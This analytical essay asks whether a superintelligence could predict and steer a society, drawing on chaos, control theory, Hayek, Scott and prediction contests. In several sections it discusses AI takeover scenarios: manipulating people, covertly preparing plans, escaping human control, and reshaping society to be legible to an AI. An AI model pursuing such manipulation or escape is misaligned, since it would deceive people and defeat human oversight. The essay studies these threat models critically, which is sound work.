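# Can a superintelligence plan and steer a society? Legibility, predictability and control of the social world

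## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans, and than organised groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that such a system could predict how people will respond to its actions and use that knowledge to steer a whole society towards an outcome of its choosing. Critics reply that societies are too poorly recorded, too hard to forecast or too hard to influence for any planner to do this, however intelligent. The dispute draws on the mathematics of chaos, control theory (the engineering study of how to steer a changing system) and social science research on forecasting and persuasion.

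AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, retells the kind of story in dispute. Engineers keep a very capable AI system confined but talk to it. The system says something to one of them that slightly changes the tone of voice they use with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow but the system foresaw in full, and it ends with "nanofactories" that can kill everyone.

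AI Impacts answers that no intelligence could make the predictions such a plan needs, because the chain of events will at some point pass through a chaotic process, in which tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. The same page concedes that many people's views do not depend on the story. It is an extreme case, but milder scenarios need some of the same foresight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes a form of manipulation in which an AI nudges a person who is choosing between two actions towards the one that favours the AI's plan. Such a nudge is easy to imagine, but critics doubt that the AI could know, months or years ahead, which action that is.

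### The argument in steps

Written out, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. To steer a society towards a distant outcome, a planner needs that society to be legible (the planner can get the facts that matter as data), predictable (the planner can forecast its course from what it knows now) and directable (the planner has actions that reliably move it).
2. Every real society lacks at least one of these properties to the degree that such steering needs.
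3. More intelligence does not make up the shortfall, because the shortfall lies in the world and not in the planner.
4. So even a superintelligence could not steer a society towards a distant outcome.

On legibility, the physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power would still not tell anyone that human bodies contain DNA. Facts that depend on history have to come from observation, and psychology is among the sciences full of them. Nielsen also thinks the existential risk from superintelligence is real, so a person can accept part of the argument and reject its conclusion. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) concerns both prediction and control. It describes a possible future in which AI can run only slightly more complicated schemes than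 people can before the world's uncertainties overwhelm the planning. Grace's own guess, however, is that there is a lot of room above human performance, though "it isn't obvious".

A critic has to show only that society lacks enough of one property, while a defender has to show that it has enough of all three, or else attack step 1 by arguing that a takeover needs less of them than the critic thinks. The disagreement is almost entirely about the words "to the degree". Nobody denies that governments hold censuses or that advertising sells things, and no one seriously thinks that a planner could know everything about everyone. Step 3 extends the conclusion to a superintelligence. Without it, the argument covers only planners of roughly human ability.

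### A model of steering

Control engineers describe this sort of problem with two equations, and they give the vague words above something to attach to:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t), v(t))

- x(t) is the *state*: the full set of facts about the society at time t on which its next moment depends. It includes what people own, believe and intend, and what they expect of one another.
- u(t) is the *action* the planner takes at time t, such as a message, a purchase or a threat.
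- w(t) is the *disturbance*: whatever else pushes on the society that the planner neither chooses nor knows in advance, such as a drought or an invention abroad.
- f is the rule that turns the present state, the action and the disturbance into the next state.
- y(t) is the *observation*, the part of the state that reaches the planner. The function h stands for the measuring process (surveys, cameras, bank records) and v(t) for its errors.

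**Legibility** is the degree to which a distant planner can get the important facts about a society as usable data. In the model, it is how precisely the observations so far determine the parts of x(t) that the outcome depends on. A planner might have an enormous record and still lack a crucial fact, such as what a dozen generals privately intend.

**Predictability** is the degree to which a forecaster can work out future states from information available now. It is always relative to a quantity, a time span and a body of information, and the question "is society predictable?" has no answer until someone fills in all of these. One common measure takes a quantity z some way ahead and the best forecast ẑ that the information allows, and computes

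1 − (average squared error of ẑ) / (variance of z).

A score of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and a score of 0 means they are only as accurate as predicting the average of past behaviour. The *prediction horizon* is the time span at which the score falls to about 0. The *irreducible error* is the error that remains in the best possible forecast from a given body of information. New data may reduce this error, but by definition better analysis of the same data cannot.

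**Directability** is the degree to which identifiable actions reliably move a society towards a chosen outcome. If G is the set of states that would count as success, directability is the amount by which the planner's best way of choosing actions raises the chance of ending up in G, compared with doing nothing. A *lever* is an action with a known effect on the outcome. A careless remark may well change history, but it is not a lever if the speaker cannot tell in which direction.

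Everyday cases pull the properties apart. A lottery is about as legible as anything gets: the organisers publish the rules and they know every ball in the machine and every ticket sold. Yet in a draw of six numbers from 49, each ticket has one chance in 13,983,816, and the records do nothing to improve on that. (The organisers can forecast next year's takings quite well, which is why the quantity has to be named.)

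Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can change when it happens. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace emphasized this contrast in *Essay on probabilities*. He recounts how Alexis Clairaut calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Halley's comet and predicted that the comet would next pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759, a forecast that Laplace counted as verified. He also remarks that people never prayed for the sun and planets to stop, because observation had soon shown that such prayers were futile.

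A room with a thermostat is directable without a weather forecast. Suppose that each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the temperature outside, and that the heater can add up to 3°C an hour. Holding the room at 20°C then takes 0.1 × (20 − outside temperature) degrees of heating an hour, which the heater can supply on any night down to −10°C. The thermostat needs only a thermometer and a switch. On a colder night the room ends up below 20°C even with the heater at full power, so the limit is the heater's maximum output. Control also makes the room predictable, so someone who knows about the thermostat can forecast tomorrow's indoor temperature without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

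Legibility can be nearly absent too. A fire alarm empties a theatre whether or not anybody has a list of who is inside.

### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that enough intelligence brings complete foresight is much older than computers. In 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of every being in it, and that is vast enough to analyse this data. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers usually call it Laplace's demon. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) trace the common belief that a superintelligence would have nearly unbounded power partly to this picture. On this view, if the world is as regular as Laplace thought, a clever enough agent should be able to exploit the regularity in any domain. They dispute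 this belief with an argument based on chaos.

In the model, Laplace's intelligence is a special case of a planner. It sees the whole state, so y(t) equals x(t). There is no disturbance, because nothing lies outside the universe it describes. It knows f exactly and has all the computing power it needs to apply it. It forecasts perfectly but never acts, so the passage contains no u(t). A superintelligence inside a society would differ in all these respects. Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and he went on to explain probability as a way of reasoning in partial ignorance.

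In *Facing Complexity*, the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson (2011) raises two problems for the demon that do not depend on chaos. He argues that a description of every particle would not by itself yield things like money or a revolution, which exist at another scale. He adds that a complete model of the universe would have to contain itself, and so on without end. A planner faces a similar problem because it belongs to the society it models and must forecast its own plans too. Both objections concern perfect forecasts, however, and do not rule out planning with a rough model of part of the world.

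The modern version of the assumption owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) quotes and criticises. He names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, an AI would use strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which approaches the subject from software engineering, includes forecasting and social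 and psychological modelling in its list of the abilities Bostrom describes.

In the terms above, strategizing relies on predictability, and social manipulation relies on directability. *Superintelligence 8* reports that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This standard is relative, so it leaves open how far ahead the best strategist can predict events. Being far better than everyone else at ten-year political forecasts would be very useful if such forecasts can be accurate, but rather less useful if even the best possible ones are poor.

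Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, build the assumption into their definition of intelligence. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they count anything that does the work of predicting and steering the world as intelligent, whatever machinery is inside it. For example, the stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate.

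They separate forecasting from steering by how an outsider could grade each. A grader can score a forecast objectively by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Two minds with the same starting information should therefore converge on the same forecasts as they improve. Skill at steering does not determine the destination, so two equally skilled minds may steer toward opposite ends. The qualification "with the same starting information" matters in this dispute because the definition does not settle how good the shared forecast would be. For example, two perfect forecasters would assign the same probabilities in a fair lottery, but neither would know which numbers will win.

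### What "steering" and "could not" mean

People mean different things when they say that a superintelligence could steer society. On the *strong reading*, the system draws up a detailed plan spanning years and carries it out more or less as written, as in the story about the tone of voice. In its pure form this is an *open-loop plan*, in which the planner fixes the whole sequence of actions u(0), u(1), u(2), ... at the start and never looks at the results. On the *weak reading*, the system reaches its outcome by whatever route becomes available. It works by *feedback*, choosing each action after observing what the earlier ones did, so it needs a rule for turning observations into actions rather than a script.

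A script is a rule that ignores the observations. If a script can succeed, some rule can succeed, but the reverse does not follow, so a proof that no script could work would not refute the weak reading. The size of the target also matters. Making one named person prime minister in ten years' time is a small G. "Humans can no longer switch the system off" is a large one, because it covers an enormous number of possible states of the world, and a planner that would accept any of them has less to foresee.

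Many defenders explicitly hold the weak reading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who think it impossible to predict precisely what would follow the escape of a superintelligence, but who still forecast that human civilisation would not survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using the example of a chess engine, whose moves a weaker player cannot foresee even though the player can easily foresee who will win. These claims are about what humans can predict about the machine, while the critics' argument is about what the machine can predict about humans. The two sides sometimes use the word "unpredictable" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

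Other cases fall in between. *Superintelligence 8* describes the takeover scenario in Bostrom's book as including a stage of covert preparation in which the AI makes a "robust long term plan". A robust plan presumably survives some surprises, but the phrase leaves open whether the AI foresaw them or only kept enough in reserve to cope. Gershenson makes a related distinction between prediction, which means acting before a disturbance does its damage, and adaptation, which means changing behaviour in response to it. He recommends adaptation to engineers because prediction so often fails, and under the weak reading the AI also relies on adaptation.

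"Could not" is also ambiguous. Heninger and Johnson use it in a demanding sense. Their superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability and computing power and is restricted only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to every lesser system. Other claims of impossibility are weaker than they sound. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can build a general AI because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human mind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible.

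A more modest claim is that a superintelligence would steer *no better than well-equipped humans*. Grace points out that the fair comparison is with people who have the latest AI tools, a standard that rises as the tools improve. An AI artist would work far faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the image generators of late 2022. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman defend a version of this claim for long-term goals. It is weaker than the claim that steering is impossible, since society might be fairly steerable and the AI still have no edge over its opponents. But it is also easier to refute, because even a small edge can decide a contest. Grace lists competitive tasks among those where AI systems probably can beat humans, even if neither side ends up with more than the humans had to begin with.

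## Whether a society can be turned into data

The case against legibility comes largely from the socialist calculation debate among economists. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state, with no market for machines and raw materials, would have no rational way to decide how to use them. Over the next few decades socialists replied that officials could work it out, and Mises's allies disagreed. The debate was about how to run an economy well rather than how to take one over, but sceptics about AI planning now draw on the arguments made by Mises's side, and their opponents use many of the socialists' replies.

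### What planners miss

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the most influential argument in the debate, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and a well-chosen committee of experts might hold the best of it. The other kind is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", as when someone knows that a certain machine is idle, that a warehouse has surplus stock or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek thought that such facts could not reach a central authority as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

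Prices convey some of this information instead. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of users economise on it, although hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts and can learn the rest from prices. He conceded that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result, but claimed that no mind ever has it. This is a serious argument even against planning by a superintelligence, because a cleverer planner who receives the same reports still lacks the information they leave out.

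Hayek also thought that much useful knowledge does not consist of facts. In a 1952 passage reproduced in the blog post *quotation of the day 3803* (2022), he wrote that a merchant's special knowledge may be a technique for finding out the circumstances in some trade. Nobody can acquire such knowledge "once and for all". A planner who recorded everything a merchant knew would still need the merchant to find out what had changed since.

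Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the separate point that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings. She experiences these as a single impression and could not list them, so if head office asked for her data, she could honestly report only a bad feeling.

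The political scientist James Scott studied what happens when planners act on sparse records. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with the state forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much timber, and therefore how much revenue, a forest would yield. They took little interest in anything else living there, such as the plants villagers used for fodder and medicine.

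To count the trees, a forester gave each of his assistants a known number of nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree. The assistants walked through a plot side by side and hammered the right nail into every tree they passed. The forester then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get the number of trees of each size. Foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained and multiplied that by the number of trees.

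An old mixed forest was still awkward to count and cut, so the foresters began growing forests to suit their tables. They cleared the undergrowth, felled the old trees and planted straight rows of trees of the same age and a single species, often Norway spruce. The tables now worked very well because the trees really were nearly alike.

The first crop of spruce, which took about eighty years to mature, also grew very well, but it was living off soil that the old forest had built up. Later plantings did worse. Insects that fed on spruce had plenty of food, and storms flattened whole stands of trees that were all the same height. Scott quotes an estimate that output fell by 20 to 30 per cent within two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters eventually put out nest boxes for birds and raised ant colonies to replace what they had cleared away.

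The foresters had measured the timber accurately but left out the things it depended on, and they realized this only after destroying them. Planners tend to lose know-how in the same way. Scott calls this know-how *metis*, and people acquire it through long practice at tasks that are similar but never quite the same.

### Four different claims

These writers give different reasons why a planner's records are inadequate, and people on both sides often treat them as one. In the model of steering, the reasons correspond to different faults in the planner's observation of the state, y(t) = h(x(t), v(t)), where h is the measuring process and v(t) is its error.

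- **Nobody has collected the facts.** The half-empty ship is part of x(t), but h leaves it out. More instruments would put it in.
- **People cannot state the facts.** The bank manager's cues are also part of x(t), but a measuring process that relies on her words will miss them. A camera might not.
- **The facts do not exist until people act.** Demand for a product that nobody has imagined is not yet in x(t), so no measuring process can find it. At best the planner can forecast it.
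- **The people who report the facts falsify them.** Here v(t) is not random noise. Somebody with an interest in the outcome chooses it.

Money and effort alone can fix only a failure to collect the facts. The other problems are harder to fix, though a planner can work around some of them.

### Could a computer do the sums?

A planner with perfect records would still have to work out what to do with them, and for years economists debating central planning argued mostly about this. In the 1930s Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a socialist state could find the solution by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, raise a price wherever demand exceeded supply, and lower it wherever supply exceeded demand.

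By 1967 Lange thought that even this was unnecessary, since a computer would solve the equations "in less than a second". He saw the market as a calculating device from before electronics. But in the same essay he accepted that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer, and that the actual market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

How long would the calculation take? The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked this out for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in fixed proportion. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed it for industrial planning. With n quantities to choose, m constraints (so much steel, so many hours of labour) and a tolerated error of ε, the best guarantee that Shalizi knew of puts the number of arithmetic steps in proportion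 to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, the time needed to compute a plan grows roughly as n^3.5. A plan with 1,000 times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion (1,000^3.5) times as long to compute.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and computing a single plan takes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

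Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. Tolerating an error of 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent only halves the time. Splitting up the problem would save much more. If the thousand places were independent, the computer could plan each in a second and finish in about 17 minutes. But they compete for the same workers, among other things. Shalizi remarks that a planner who ignores these connections and lets each part plan for itself has recreated something very like firms in a market. Fixed costs are a further problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a minimum cost however few people are on it, and no general method finds the best plan quickly when many costs behave like that.

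The thousand-year estimate is the part of Shalizi's argument that people remember, but it has held up worst. In a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". The mathematician Martin Grötschel has pointed out that a benchmark production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly like n^2.38. It would cut Shalizi's factor of 30 billion to about 14 million, although it relies on a matrix multiplication method that is impractical on real machines. A shortage of computing power or good algorithms is a limitation of the planner, not the world, so a superintelligence might well reduce it.

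The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who both favour socialist planning, think the problem is already manageable. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* gives an algorithm for working out the resources needed to produce a given list of desired outputs. If each of n products has k direct inputs on average, the work grows only in proportion to k × n × log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. With 12 billion goods and a hundred inputs each, one round takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, a small job for a data centre.

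Shalizi objects that this calculation only adds up what a plan requires after somebody has chosen the plan. It assumes there is one way to make each good, but Kantorovich developed his method because factories can make the same good in several ways. This is a good objection if the aim is to find the best plan for a whole economy. A planner with a short list of fixed aims, such as a government at war, may care much more about the totals.

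Large firms are a better argument for planning than either algorithm. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, since most people work inside organisations where managers give instructions. Shalizi accepts that planning works in limited domains with good data and a clear goal. A firm has an obvious goal, profit, and can take its prices from the market outside. A state that planned everything would have to decide for itself how many towels are worth one extra nappy, and do the same for every other pair of goods.

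Shalizi knows of no good solution to this last problem, which is a real obstacle for anyone who wants a plan that satisfies the public. It is much less of an obstacle for an AI with its own aims, which could leave the supply of towels to others.

### What the records now contain

Hayek's half-empty ship is now fairly easy to find. International rules require larger ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio. The signal also includes how deep the hull sits in the water, which analysts use to estimate the cargo. Shops track their stock by computer, phones log where their owners go, and card payments record how much people spend and where. Much of the information Hayek thought statisticians couldn't collect is now stored in databases. A planner would still have to buy, demand or steal access from the many companies and governments that own them, but that is easier than interviewing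 every merchant.

A language model can read a complaint letter or repair log directly, and its owner can decide later what to look for. In older record systems, a clerk had to put each case into a category, and whatever did not fit the form was lost. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), an essay on Scott's legacy, the political scientist Henry Farrell asks whether language models can capture tacit knowledge better than bureaucratic rules did, and leaves the question open. He observes that a model simplifies the text it learns from but is not itself a rule or anything like one. It therefore falls outside Scott's contrast between metis and the formal knowledge of engineers.

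According to the Cosmos Institute, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could use cameras, language and sensors to put tacit knowledge into usable form, and so erode the traditional advantage of decentralised decisions. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical in a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate. He reads Hayek as implying that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge, partly because markets create new information as well as pass on existing information.

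The Cosmos Institute's essay defends Hayek and Polanyi at greater length, starting with an apparent counterexample. Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, yet self-driving cars are now very good. They did not need drivers to explain how to drive, so a machine may be able to acquire knowledge that people cannot state. The essay replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets another person's intentions. It adds that any recording of her meeting would leave things out, perhaps the handshake or the pauses, because someone has to decide what to record.

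This last point is true, but it isn't enough to support the essay's argument. The bank manager also notices only part of the meeting. A planner wants to know whether the recording is enough to forecast whether the borrower will repay, and the only way to find out is to measure it. It is also risky to rest an argument on the claim that AI does badly at social reasoning. One reader of the essay commented that predictions of that kind have fared poorly over the past decade.

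*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis in computer science, raises a more radical objection. It argues that systems which sort and predict people reduce ambiguous, changing behaviour to fixed categories, and that predicting complex behaviour "with precision" is impossible in principle. But a planner may not need that precision if rough probabilities are enough.

Some facts do not exist until people act, so better records of the present cannot capture them. Sony's own surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The Cosmos Institute argues that no data could have contained a preference that the product helped to create. Lange had said much the same about television, noting that the industry creates the demand for sets and not the other way round. Sony did find out by selling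 the Walkman, and an AI could also run trials and learn from them, but it could not look up the results beforehand. That is a serious difficulty for a planner following a fixed plan, but a mild one for a planner who can wait and adjust.

False reports constantly troubled Soviet planners because managers had good reasons to lie about their stocks and capacity. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy, since the usual methods for noisy data assume that errors are not biased in one direction. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on the history of Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who complained that cleaning the data took 90 per cent of his time. Digital traces are harder to fake than a form because people mostly leave them while doing something else. But ships that carry sanctioned oil switch off their transponders or broadcast false positions. When people learn which record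 matters, they often change what it shows, which economists call Goodhart's law.

One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay thought its standard for planning was too high. Total central planning may be impossible, the reader wrote, but a state with machine vision, sensors and language models could plan far more than any state does now, and do a lot of damage in the process. This reply matters most here because Hayek's standard is whether a planner could do better than the market, and a planner who wants only control need not meet it. Acemoglu's example is the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians. Soviet records were far too crude for running a farm well, but they were good enough for seizing its grain. In Acemoglu's view, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right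 allocation.

### The school in Minab

Even accurate records go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

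The targeting system was Maven, made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The review is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

If the reports are right, the attackers' record of the site was out of date. In the model, the planner at time t was acting on an observation of x from an earlier time, and analysing that observation faster would not have updated it. Speed may even make things worse by removing the hours in which an analyst might have checked again. But a more careful system could have noticed the age of the images and asked for new ones. US Central Command seems to hope for something like this. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures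 and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The case is therefore only weak evidence about the limits of a superintelligence, though it is better evidence that an army with satellites can still misidentify a building.

### Remaking society to fit the records

Scott also found that powerful planners often change a society until they can record it well, as the Prussian foresters did with a forest. He describes how states imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers that gave each plot a definite owner. Before these changes, an official from the capital might have needed a local guide to learn who farmed a field and what they owed on it, but afterwards the official could look it up.

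Markets also sort things into standard categories. Farrell recalls William Cronon's history of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into standard grades. A grain elevator could then mix the crops of many farms in one bin, and a distant buyer could trade a grade of wheat without seeing any of it. The grades left out much about each farmer's crop, and they changed how farmers grew and sold wheat because the market now paid by grade.

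The Cosmos Institute's essay concludes that a planner would destroy the system it needed to model. This is a strong objection to the idea that a planner could run the existing economy better. But Scott's history suggests that a planner who cares about control might see the destruction as progress, since foresters cut down mixed forests to replace them with forests whose trees they could count. A sufficiently powerful AI would not need to understand how a thousand street markets work if it could move all their trade onto a payment system it could read.

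The simplified society may then fail, as the spruce did. Farrell counts Soviet collectivisation and China's Great Famine among the disasters that this kind of planning helped to cause. But failure can be slow, and it does not always remove the planners from power. An AI still working in secret would be more tightly constrained by its lack of courts and police, which states already had when they fixed surnames and redrew farmland. It would have to rely on the records that people already produce for their own reasons, which now include most of their messages and purchases.

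## How well rich data predict lives and popularity

A planner with good records still has to turn them into forecasts. Since 2017, social scientists have run large contests to test how well this can be done. The organisers give many teams the same detailed data about people's lives, withhold some of the outcomes, and score each team's predictions of those outcomes. The scores have mostly been disappointing. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the data lack something important or because chance decides much of what happens to people.

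### Where the error comes from

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a teenager's average grade, y, from a set of recorded facts, x. The forecaster trains a model on a sample of other children, and the model gives a prediction f(x). Children with identical records still get different grades, which vary around some average m(x). The expected squared error of the prediction is the sum of three parts:

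E[(y − f(x))²] = (E[f(x)] − m(x))² + Var(f(x)) + Var(y | x)

- **Bias**, which enters as a square, is the gap between m(x) and the model's average prediction over all the training samples the forecaster might have drawn.
- **Variance** is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another.
- **Noise** is the spread of grades among children whose records are identical.

Suppose such children average 3.0 on the American scale, which goes up to 4, and the model predicts 2.8 on average, so the squared bias is 0.04. If the variance is 0.08 and the noise is 0.36, the expected squared error is 0.48. A better model could remove the bias and a larger sample would reduce the variance, but neither would reduce the noise.

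Researchers usually report R², which compares the squared error with the variance of the outcome. If every group of identical children looked like the one above, and grades overall had a variance of 0.60, R² would be 1 − 0.48/0.60 = 0.2. The best possible model using the same records would score 1 − 0.36/0.60 = 0.4. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11 per cent smaller than if the forecaster had predicted the average grade for everyone.

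The noise is the irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for someone who has x and nothing else. If the forecaster learns another fact, z, the old noise splits in two:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z) | x] + Var(E[y | x, z] | x)

The first term is the noise that remains, and the second is the part that z explains. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, distinguish *epistemic* error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from *aleatoric* error, which is inherent randomness. When a coin has landed but is still covered, anyone who hasn't looked has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, and that error is epistemic. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can say how predictable an outcome will eventually become, because nobody can tell when all the epistemic error has been removed.

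This is right, but it helps neither critics nor defenders much, because a bad score does not show either that lives are random or that the missing facts exist and are available.

### A contest to predict children's lives

The best-known contest is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which focused on families formed by unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children. They also visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary.

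The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (roughly, perseverance), material hardship, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job and whether the carer had joined a training scheme. The teams could train their models on these outcomes for half of the families. This made the task easier than real forecasting, where nobody has future outcomes to learn from.

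Valid submissions came from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them brought little improvement. Matthew Salganik, who led the project, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that the results had really surprised him and that he must have thought beforehand that machine learning was "somehow magic".

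The lowest scores need careful interpretation, because a useful model of a rare event can have a low R². *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which proposes a different measure, reports that only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. A model that correctly found that half of the families faced a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other half a 10 per cent risk would have an R² of less than 0.03, even though it would be very useful for finding families at risk.

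To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They chose many of the children because their grades had turned out much better or worse than the winning model predicted.

Some children experienced an important event after the last data collection at age nine. Bella, as the paper calls her, had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A much smaller change affected Charles, who attended an online school. For one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. After his mother moved him back upstairs, his grades recovered.

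In other cases the facts existed at the time, but the survey missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model treated her like every other child who chose that answer and predicted 2.71, but her average was 1.25.

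These stories are plausible, but a bad year is easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and many children lose a parent and keep up their grades. The interviewers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and Lundberg and colleagues explain why a long list might not help either. With 1,000 variables, even a model that considers them only singly and in pairs has 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. More variables reduce the noise, but they can make the bias and variance worse unless the number of children grows too. The alternative to adding children is to know from other sources which variables matter, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts know this. A superintelligence might, which would be an advantage, but it still could not find the death of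 Bella's father in records that stop at age nine.

### Records of whole countries

Government registers solve the problem of small samples. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish records of jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short sentence in an artificial language, with a separate "word" for each occupation, diagnosis and level of income. Their model, life2vec, learned from these sentences much as a language model learns from text, by filling in hidden words. They then trained it to predict which people aged roughly 35 to 55 would die in the next four years.

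Savcisens and colleagues present the results as evidence that accurate predictions about individuals are possible after all. The model scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11 per cent better than the best rival method. Because the scale is a kind of correlation, the squared score, about 0.17, is loosely comparable to R². That is no better than the best result for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. Scientific American put the model's accuracy at about 78 per cent, but warned that it was hard to know what accuracy meant here. If one person in a hundred dies, predicting that everybody will live is 99 per cent accurate.

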